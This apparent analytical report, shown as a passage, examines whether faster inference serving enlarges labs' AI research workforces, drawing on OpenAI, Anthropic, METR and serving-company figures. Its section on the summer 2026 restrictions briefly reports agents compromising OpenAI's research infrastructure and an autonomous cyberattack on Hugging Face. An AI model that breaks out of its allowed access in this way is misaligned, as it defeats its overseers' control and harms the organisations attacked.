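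Both accounts include load balancing, down to how a chip divides work among its cores, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still found imbalances that people had missed. This suggests that the April work had not exhausted the possible savings. Without a figure for the later work, however, it is unclear whether the gains were shrinking.

OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to show compounding, which would be results from several rounds on the same model and chips, along with the number of AI workers in each. Its statement that the model's contribution makes it "optimistic about how the pace of optimizations will accelerate" is a forecast.

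### A larger saving of unknown origin

In June 2026, the news site The Information reported a much larger saving. According to one person with knowledge of the discussions, OpenAI engineers had told colleagues that they could cut the cost of inference by more than half. When they applied the new techniques to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, serving those visitors at one point took only a couple of hundred GPUs.

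Halving the cost doubles the output, which is more than OpenAI's two published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol can explain. If the engineers were describing the same work, load balancing and configuration would have had to increase output by a further factor of about 1.4, but they may have been describing something else. The Information did not know what OpenAI had done and did not say whether AI found the techniques.

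The method matters because some of the possibilities The Information lists would not raise serving efficiency as defined here. For example, sending easy questions to a smaller model saves money, but the customer gets a different model's output. Caching, by contrast, saves work without changing the answer.

The traffic was also unusual. OpenAI restricts how much visitors without an account can use ChatGPT, so they probably account for little of its usage. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* adds that it is unknown how many GPUs the service previously needed, and that the saving may not carry over to the full product. Research agents differ even more from guest users because they run for hours and build up long histories.

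The Decoder also mentions a new open-source method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that speeds up inference requests by 60 to 85%. Any lab can adopt published methods, so a sudden fall in a company's costs is weak evidence that its own AI workers caused it.

### Agent-written kernels at serving companies

Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses, describes in *Agentic kernels in production* how agents profile a complete model to find where time is lost, then change the code and test it inside the company's serving system. On the image generator Qwen-Image, the agents cut the time per step from 245.6 to 141.8 milliseconds, a 1.73x speedup. On FLUX.2, another image generator, they cut latency by 15.2%, a 1.18x speedup.

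The agents improved language models much less, raising output by at most 5.5% on models such as MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2. Baseten says engineers have already spent more effort on language-model kernels, which leaves less room for improvement. AI research workers run on language models, so the 5.5% figure is the relevant one. It would take the invented laboratory from 20,000 workers to 21,100.

Faster individual kernels accounted for only 7.6 of the 42.3 percentage points that the agents saved on Qwen-Image. Most of the rest came from merging operations and removing repeated work. For example, at each step the software ran the model once with the user's prompt and once without it, and both times it computed some values that did not depend on the prompt. The agents made it save and reuse those values. But agents can remove each piece of unnecessary work only once.

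Baseten's system also saves its successful kernels and keeps notes on what worked and what failed. The company expects each run to do better because it starts with more experience, but it has not published results from successive runs that would show this. Databricks had trouble with similar notes in its kernel-writing system, Proteus. In one long run, agents used most of their tokens fetching and sorting notes, which did not make the next kernel better. Databricks now gives the agents only a few short lessons, each pairing a situation with an action.

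The Databricks results are also narrower than the headline speedup of 1.8 to 5.2 times may suggest. The company describes one kernel in detail, which updates the running memory in Qwen 3.5 122B. The agents cut its time from 0.025 to 0.018 milliseconds. The kernel's best speedup on any input shape was 1.6 times, and the code that achieved it is safe only for that shape. Databricks gives timings for individual kernels but not for the whole model, and it does not say that the kernels now serve customers.

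Together AI, another serving company, has gone further toward routine use. Its *Together Compiler*, announced in November 2026, uses agents to optimize an open-weight model in under 24 hours, work that used to take experts weeks for each combination of model and chip. The system raises throughput by up to 3.7 times. The highest figure comes from AMD's MI355X chip, according to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026). The company uses the system in its own shared service, but customers with dedicated deployments can get the full version only in a beta program.

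Finding an efficiency improvement sooner helps even if engineers would have found it later. Suppose a laboratory uses a model for 26 weeks, and tuning makes it 25% more efficient. If the tuned version is ready at once instead of after four weeks, the laboratory gets about 3% more output over the model's lifetime. This gain is small and does not grow from one model to the next.

At Together AI, an engineer must approve every change before it reaches production, no matter how well the agents did in testing. The rule is sensible because a faulty kernel can take down a service, but it could also limit the serving loop. Agents already write kernels faster than people can read them, and extra AI workers can write more kernels without adding reviewers. Cross notes that Together AI has not published how its review works. If reviewers mostly rely on automatic tests, the rule may not slow the loop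 much.

Together AI's *AI agents to automate complex engineering tasks* describes agents that help develop methods for faster inference. This work could take days or weeks and needed constant attention because runs often failed. The agents now handle much more of it, while engineers oversee the training. This resembles OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor its draft model. In both cases, the immediate benefit is that engineers have more time for other improvements.

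Irregular agent traffic is another reason to prefer results from complete systems to kernel timings. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* warns that variation in caching and scheduling during real agent sessions can swamp a clear kernel gain measured on uniform inputs. OpenAI says it checks improvements on the whole system. Its 20% figure is therefore better evidence of how many workers a laboratory could run than a much larger speedup of a single kernel.

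### Would engineers have found the same savings?

OpenAI does not compare its savings with what humans alone would have achieved, and human developers often find savings of this size, such as the gains of 28% in vLLM and 27% in SGLang. Those projects may have had more obvious faults left to fix than OpenAI's private system, which would make OpenAI's 20% saving harder to achieve. But OpenAI's figure comes from a post that advertises its models as cheaper than a competitor's, and the post does not include GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate.

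Together AI has published a rare direct comparison of agent-written and human-written kernels. Its engineers had hand-written "megakernels", which run a model's whole forward pass as a single program so that the chip does not pause between operations. *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that agent-written kernels produced 2,118 tokens per second on an NVIDIA B200, 28% more than the megakernels' 1,649.

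The test used a tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B. At 16 bits per weight, its weights take up about 2.5 gigabytes, which a B200 can load about 3,200 times per second. The reported speeds are below this rate, so the test probably served a single user, generating one token each time the GPU loaded the weights. If so, the result is weak evidence of how much serving would improve at the large batch sizes that a big AI workforce would need. The engineers' code was also a year old, and they might have improved it too if they had kept working on it.

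Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports a similar win over human experts, using a system that tests hundreds of versions of a kernel and feeds the results back to a language model. Meta uses it on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on its own MTIA chips, mainly for models that recommend content. Neither company says how well its experts would have done with as much time and as many tests as the agents.

The best sign that AI labor made a difference at OpenAI is the configuration work, because the company explains why people had not already done it. There were too many combinations for engineers to test, and the model made it practical to tune each workload separately. The work had lacked cheap and plentiful labor, as the labor channel requires. But more workers would help only until they had tuned every important workload. After that, little would remain to be done until the model, the chips or the traffic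 changed.

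## Usage and spending records from AI laboratories

A laboratory can use saved chip time for many things besides AI workers. Records of agent use and chip spending give some idea of what laboratories choose. In September 2026, OpenAI published such figures for its research staff. In mid-August, the staff's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

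OpenAI calculated its figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by adding up the hours that agents spent running and dividing by a standard eight-hour day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including sub-agents' hours. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'.

The dollar figures show what an outside customer would have paid for the same tokens through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and infrastructure engineers. The figures leave out a small part of agent use.

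OpenAI did not publish an average, but the two percentiles imply a minimum. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day, even if everyone else uses nothing.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives newer figures from a second OpenAI report. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of inference. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

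### Agent-hours, dollars and labor

An agent that runs day and night completes three agent-workdays per day. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher could therefore mean that each researcher keeps one agent running around the clock. The investor Tunguz compares it to paying for a second and third shift, rather than to a threefold rise in productivity. Actual use comes more in bursts. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

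Runtime is also a misleading measure of serving gains. If faster serving lets an agent finish a 100-minute job in 80 minutes, the same work counts as fewer agent-hours. OpenAI does not say whether it counts time an agent spends waiting for an experiment.

An hour of agent work can also be worth a lot or nothing. Agents finish 79% of run-monitoring tasks without help but only 25% of tasks that involve writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers AI contributions hard to compare with human effort, partly because people tend to report successes rather than failures.

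One survey suggests that the agents are worth much less than their hours imply. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, the median answer means that 5.7 workdays of agent time were worth about as much as 0.4 of a person.

The difference matters for the serving loop because e, the size of each round's gain relative to the one before, depends on the AI workers' share of all research labor. That share is 85% when measured in hours (5.7 ÷ 6.7) but 29% when based on the survey (0.4 ÷ 1.4). The lower share would make e about a third as large. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but Anthropic's figure for its own research is similar. The company estimates that in August its model Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from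 a broad prompt under human supervision.

Dollar values also don't correspond to a fixed number of tokens, because the price of a token depends on the model and the speed of the service. Fast mode, for example, more than quadrupled the cost of Peter Steinberger's coding agents. Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day, the amount Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

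Price cuts can also completely hide a gain in serving efficiency. If OpenAI halved both its serving costs and its list prices, its researchers could use twice as many tokens without changing the dollar figure.

### A doubling every month

Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. The fitted growth curve allows the rate to change at certain points, so the estimate describes only the latest stretch of growth.

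Growth was uneven. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the median off OpenAI's chart as about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It stayed near $150 into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. The October figure of $2,400 is four times the mid-August figure, which is consistent with two monthly doublings.

Runtime grew only 1.8-fold over the same two months. Part of the difference may be because the dollar figure is a median and the runtime figure is an average. When agents spread from enthusiasts to ordinary researchers, the median can rise much faster than the total. The rest would come from agents using more expensive inference per hour, for example because researchers switched to a larger model.

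Doubling every month for a year would multiply usage by 4,096. The serving gains that OpenAI published in April and July combine to at most 1.73-fold, less than one doubling. New chips don't make up the difference either, since OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, or about 12% a month.

The accounting is simple:

value of agent use = chips assigned to agents × tokens per chip × price per token

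The table applies it to two periods. The dollar figures come from Willison's reading of the chart. The token figure comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, which found that the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The calculations for both periods use the generous assumptions that the two serving gains were fully in effect and that agents received their usual share of the new chips.

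| | Dollar value, April to late August | Output tokens, November to June |
|---|---|---|
| Growth for the median researcher | 12× | over 50× |
| Growth in OpenAI's chips | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| Published serving gains, at most | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| Growth left to explain | about 4× | about 13× |

The rest must come mainly from chips that OpenAI moved from other work to research agents, or from a change of models. A more expensive model raises the dollar value of each token, and a smaller one lets a chip produce more tokens. Unpublished gains in serving efficiency could explain some of it, but they would have to be much larger than the published ones.

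OpenAI probably moved the chips because agents became more useful and more people learned to use them. Johnston and colleagues report that nearly everyone at the company now uses Codex, and that the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many tokens in June as in November. Researchers and legal staff both had access to cheaper serving, so it can't explain why the researchers' use grew about four times as much.

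Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the training channel caused the increase in AI labor, because a better model made the agents worth running. The timing also fits the shutdown on July 20 of a service that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs relied on, since the chips used for those runs may have gone to agents instead. OpenAI has not published the data needed to tell which explanation is right.

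Better inference serving increases agent use only if a shortage of chips was limiting it. A researcher who used $50 of inference a day in April was probably not short of chips.

### How laboratories divide their chips

The best public figures on laboratory compute budgets are about two years old. Epoch AI estimates, in work summarized by the Longterm Wiki, that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the OpenAI estimate with the spending that two Chinese developers disclosed when they went public.

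| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final training run is the one that produces a released model. The rest of the R&D money pays for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each run from its size, the price of chips, and how fully the developer used them.

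A 20% cut in OpenAI's 2024 serving costs would have saved about $400 million. That money could have either nearly doubled spending on final training runs or raised the rest of the research compute budget by only 9%.

Denain and Wu point out that shares of spending differ from shares of computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Agents that watch experiments and restart failed ones could recover some of that time, giving the laboratory more compute for experiments without new chips. Monitoring runs is among the tasks agents do best, so this may bring gains sooner than having them write serving code.

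The 2024 budget does not show how much now goes to research agents, which hardly existed then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If its research organization had 2,000 members in August who each used an average of $2,000 of inference a day, their agents would use $1.5 billion a year at list prices, or about 3% of the compute budget. At four times that usage, as in October, the share would be about 12%. The headcount and the $2,000 average are invented, though the average is above the floor of $940.

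A small starting share explains how agent use could grow so much faster than the supply of chips. It also means the growth can't last. Starting from 3% in August, five monthly doublings would bring the agents' share above 90% by January 2027. If the invented numbers are off by a factor of two, the date moves by only a month.

Once OpenAI has given research agents all the chips it is willing to spare, the AI workforce can grow only as fast as chip supply and serving efficiency together allow. A 25% gain in serving efficiency adds little while usage is quadrupling every two months, but it would matter much more after the reallocation ends. The serving loop could therefore become more important even if the gains get no larger.

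The same rough numbers can be used for a first estimate with the method Cunningham and colleagues proposed, which values additional AI labor by its share of the research budget. If research still accounts for five-sevenths of OpenAI's compute spending, agents used about 4% of the research compute budget in August and 16% in October. A 25% larger AI workforce would then have increased research effort by about 1% in August and 4% in October. Both estimates are probably too high, because list prices usually exceed the cost of the chips and the calculation leaves out researchers' salaries.

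### Where saved chip time can go

Customers compete with researchers for any chips that more efficient inference frees. Epoch AI estimates that global demand for tokens grows about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The ratio of demand to supply therefore almost triples each year. If every provider matched OpenAI's July efficiency gain of at most 44%, that would offset only about four months of growth in the ratio.

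The demand figure is based on the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed, so it can miss demand that their chips could not meet. A 10-fold rise therefore shows that providers were able to process 10 times as many tokens, whether through smaller models, better software or chips they moved from other work. Epoch AI's estimates of current demand and supply also overlap, with demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second and the supply from NVIDIA's newest chips at 500 million to 20 billion. The price of chip time is a more direct sign of scarcity, and it rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

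A laboratory can pass a saving on to customers by cutting its prices, but customers then buy more tokens, and serving those tokens takes up the freed chips. OpenAI expects usage to grow similarly as models become more capable and businesses take on work that used to require too much specialist time.

Sales to customers can still lead to more AI workers later, because the revenue pays for chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. This spending could strengthen the loop between cheaper serving and more research, but it falls outside the fixed-compute case because it involves buying chips.

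Longer reasoning and larger models use more chip time for each answer. OpenAI used at least part of its April serving gain to run a more capable model, GPT-5.5. When a laboratory does the same with its research agents, it gets more capable workers instead of additional ones.

More agents also need more monitoring. After the security incidents of July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its research systems. Suppose a laboratory starts having another model check everything its agents do, and the checking takes a tenth as much chip time as the agents themselves. If serving becomes 25% more efficient at the same time, the laboratory can run only 14% more agents (1.25 ÷ 1.1).

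The remaining choice is how to split research chips between agents and experiments, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. A serving gain lets each chip do more agent work, but an experiment that trains a small model needs as many chips as before. If σ is above 1, a sensible laboratory moves a larger share of its research chips to agents. If σ is below 1, it moves a larger share to experiments, because agents would otherwise wait for them. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same.

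The rapid rise in agent use at OpenAI could therefore reflect a σ above 1, but it could also reflect agents replacing human labor, which would raise their share of chips too. Many researchers were also only starting to use agents, so the records cover a period when the laboratory was still changing how it divided its chips. The final division could be quite different.

### The summer 2026 restrictions

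Two events at OpenAI show what happened to chips when researchers suddenly couldn't use them as planned. In the first, Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI paused some training after an autonomous cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and on July 20 it temporarily shut down the container service, which provides isolated environments for training. The service returned with much tighter restrictions.

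The number of chips used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Until August 6, most of the computing in Astra-class experiments went to testing the new security measures.

The second event began on August 7, when OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The effect on total chip use was very different from that of the first event, because other models took up most of the chips that Astra-class models lost in the following week.

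The size of the restricted work can also be estimated from OpenAI's percentages. If a 17.2% rise for the other models offset about 85% of a 59.2% fall for the Astra class, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra class. Astra-class work therefore initially accounted for about a quarter of the chips in the runs OpenAI analyzed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

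Researchers could easily replace one model with another, but they could not quickly replace a service that all of this work needed. A serving gain is more like the August case, because it frees chips and leaves all their other uses available. OpenAI similarly concludes from the August data that chips remain valuable under new controls and that researchers will find other uses for them.

The August data cover one week at one company, and OpenAI had no comparison group. Some teams were probably still recovering from the July shutdown, so work on other models might have grown anyway. The data also include only reinforcement learning. They show that freed chips moved to similar work on other models, but not whether any moved to research agents.

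### Reinforcement learning uses the same software

Reinforcement learning also makes the labor channel harder to separate from the training channel, because a model in training generates its many attempts at each problem by ordinary inference. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than other training, because so much of it is inference.

Suppose generating attempts takes 80% of the chip time in a reinforcement learning run. If serving software becomes 25% faster, the run needs 16% less chip time (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1.25 = 0.84). The same chips can then do 19% more reinforcement learning, even if the laboratory adds no AI workers.

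The overlap is closest when a laboratory trains a model to act as an agent, because the model then works through long tasks with tools, much as an AI research worker does, and benefits from the same faster kernels and prefix caching. Speculative decoding may carry over less well, because the main model keeps changing during training and the draft model has to be updated to match.

Other parts of the R&D budget also include a lot of inference, because laboratories run models to produce synthetic training data and to test new versions. When a budget separates "research" from "inference", the terms usually refer to work for the laboratory and work for customers, so the split does not show how much of the research would benefit from better model serving.

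Spending records therefore can't separate the two channels. Suppose a laboratory improves its serving software in January, uses it to train a better model by April, and is running twice as many agents in June. The number of agents may have doubled because each one needs fewer chips, or because the new model is good enough to be worth using more, and the improved software contributed to both. To measure the labor channel alone, the laboratory would have to give the faster software to its research agents and keep it out of its training runs, and no company has a commercial reason to do that.

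## Statistical and field evidence on whether more AI workers speed up research

Without such a test, economists can look at how much research labor and compute AI laboratories bought as wages and chip prices changed. Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. In their growth model, a σ below 1 makes a software-only explosion implausible.

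### Estimating σ from past purchases

Whitfill and Wu assume that each laboratory buys the cheapest mix of staff and experiment compute that gives it the research effort it wants. The mix then follows

ln(K_res ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

where K_res is experiment compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory buys about σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, compute takes a growing share of research spending as it gets cheaper. When σ is below 1, its share shrinks.

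Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that the estimated σ was 2.58, which implies that labor and compute substitute for each other easily.

The other version of the model uses the number of experiments close in size to a laboratory's largest training runs, instead of raw compute. Its estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory does not allow negative values. If σ is zero, extra workers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

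To see why the answer reverses, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A laboratory keeps the same staff, buys 100 times as much experiment compute, and makes its training runs 100 times as large. It can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each one now costs ten times as much relative to wages, because it uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price.

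| | Counting raw compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls tenfold | rises tenfold |
| Amount bought per employee | rises 100-fold | unchanged |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

The purchases are the same in both columns. In the first, compute got cheaper and the laboratory bought far more of it, so the laboratory seems able to replace labor with compute. In the second, the laboratory kept buying the same amount even as what it bought got more expensive, so it seems unable to do without it.

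Noise in the data does not explain the conflict. Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, which account for their uncertainty about the inputs, imply 95% ranges that do not overlap: roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change σ, and it does.

The difference matters even if faster inference adds only 25% more workers. With labor and compute weighted equally, that would raise research effort by 12% if σ is 2.58 and by nothing if σ is 0.

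### The missing data on experiment compute

Laboratories do not publish how much compute their experiments use each year. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year.

An incorrect ratio would not affect σ if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how laboratories respond when experiments become scarcer. The second estimate then depends only on staff numbers. In effect, it reflects that headcounts barely responded to the relative price of labor once the size of training runs is held constant, but a fast-growing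 start-up may hire for many other reasons.

Some evidence suggests that the ratio did change. Davidson's reply to the compute bottleneck argument relies on near-frontier experiments having become scarcer. Denain and Wu also estimate a very different ratio for OpenAI, with about nine times as much compute going to the rest of R&D as to final training runs. Part of that gap comes from how the categories are defined, since the rest of R&D includes synthetic data and unreleased models.

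The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Financial statements give average wages for DeepMind up to 2023 but for OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using. They report 27 observations, although the date ranges they list add up to 25. A promising research result could also lead a company to raise wages and buy chips in the same year, which would look like a response to prices under this method.

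Even a perfect estimate would describe only how laboratories traded off compute against human staff before 2025, and it would not account for differences in workers' speed or ability.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Epoch AI raises a different objection to using past progress as a guide. Some of the most important improvements in AI save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so a laboratory gets most of the benefit by making its training runs bigger. Statistical analyses that account only for research effort attribute that benefit to the researchers instead.

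The main evidence is a comparison of two language model designs, the Transformer, which nearly all current models use, and the older LSTM. The Transformer matched the LSTM's performance with 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and with 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

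A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging its training runs to get such gains, so extra researchers would achieve less than the historical record implies. Researchers also find that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, and some ideas could hardly have worked earlier. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason would have been a waste of time.

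Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The largest runs in the comparison used 10¹⁸ operations, so the factor of 20,000 depends on extending the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and AI workers might be able to improve data without larger runs. Models also improved considerably in the year before the essay with little growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better.

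Earlier studies also erred in the opposite direction by assuming that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability only about threefold a year. Epoch AI now guesses tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Faster progress from the same number of researchers means higher returns to research. Overall, the essay concludes that a software explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible.

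Scale dependence is a weaker objection to the serving loop, because a laboratory can test a new caching method at full size on the model it already serves. The objection matters more if the laboratory then assigns the extra workers to improving how it trains models, because it will need large runs to test many of their ideas.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistical analysis of the existing records would add little, and that experiments are the best way forward. They propose, among other experiments, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. Randomizing the budgets would keep a laboratory's habit of giving more chips to its best teams from skewing the comparison.

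Another proposal is to test many algorithms at a range of sizes. If small runs reliably predict large ones, workers can do most of their research on few chips, and the shortage of near-frontier experiments matters less. Ho and Whitfill would also vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much each contributes. Epoch AI also recommends repeating the Transformer comparison with more compute. Tests at the frontier are hard to run because each takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

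These experiments vary compute, data or algorithms, but not the number of workers. To test the effect of a serving gain, a laboratory could randomly give some research projects 25% more agents running the same model, while keeping their human staff the same. If it also randomly gave some projects more experiment chips, it could estimate σ. If the extra agents raised progress by a much larger percentage on projects with extra chips, that would suggest σ is below 1.

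In an early-2025 trial, METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When METR tried to repeat the trial, it could not reliably measure how long each task took people who ran several agents at once. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, but regards its new data as very weak evidence of how much. An experiment on the number of agents would therefore have to compare what whole projects achieve, not hours per task.

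### Experiments and interventions at OpenAI

Companies have so far published trends instead of controlled experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI says the increase correlates with Codex adoption, but adds that its available compute also grew significantly.

The growth in compute could explain the whole rise, because researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI doesn't report how large the experiments were or how many each chip ran, and both figures would be needed to separate the two causes. The number of experiments is also a weak measure of their value, since agents can launch many poor ones.

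Other records fit the idea that agents relieve a shortage of labor. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had failed. The specialists who used to answer these questions can spend that time on other improvements.

Agents still need people for longer work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge sessions and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a human. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes tasks that failed despite help.

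Human attention can therefore limit how many agents are useful. Suppose half of all long tasks need one intervention, and a researcher has time for ten interventions a day. That researcher can oversee about 20 long tasks a day, no matter how many agents the chips can run. More capable agents would raise the limit by needing less help.

### Eight times as much code

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this represents. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Total output then rises by a factor of

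8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The result hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other research work, such as planning and analysis. The table shows the result for different values of this elasticity, which is separate from σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
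|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then take an enormous speedup, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend more time on it as it gets faster, so a smaller speedup would produce the same increase in code.

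AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code. Allowing for this, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, with a range of 2.3 to 2.7.

His METR colleague Nate Rush found a twofold gain plausible but objected to inferring so much from one measure. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives a 1.6-fold gain. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and Rush's figure for length falls within that range. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

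Rush's caution seems right. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research, but people may write extra code because AI has made it easy or enjoyable. Kwa mentions that colleagues now build tools they would never have written by hand.

The estimate is for what Kwa calls serial uplift. A serial uplift of 2.5 means that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.5 times as fast. Having 2.5 times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in each other's way. With the exponents in Davidson and Houlden's simulations (0.5 for speed and 0.3 for number of workers), a laboratory would need about 4.6 times as many workers to match a 2.5-fold speedup.

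The timing also points to better models. According to Kwa, code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also have run more agents, and the two effects can't be separated using the code count.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than any other outside group has. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

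METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

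METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work.

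The 80% figure covers AI as a whole and doesn't separate the number of agents from how capable they are or how well people use them. A company could report AI-driven acceleration whether it ran ten times as many copies of an old model or one copy of a much better model. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI labor speeds up research, but not that cheaper serving would do so.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what the result implies about labor productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on software and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on labor and experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute also grows no faster than before,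 labor has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own uplift at about 12.

Cotra's tenfold uplift is also serial. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3, making software improve two to three times as fast just by adding workers would take 10 to 39 times as many. A 25% serving gain would speed up software improvement by 7%.

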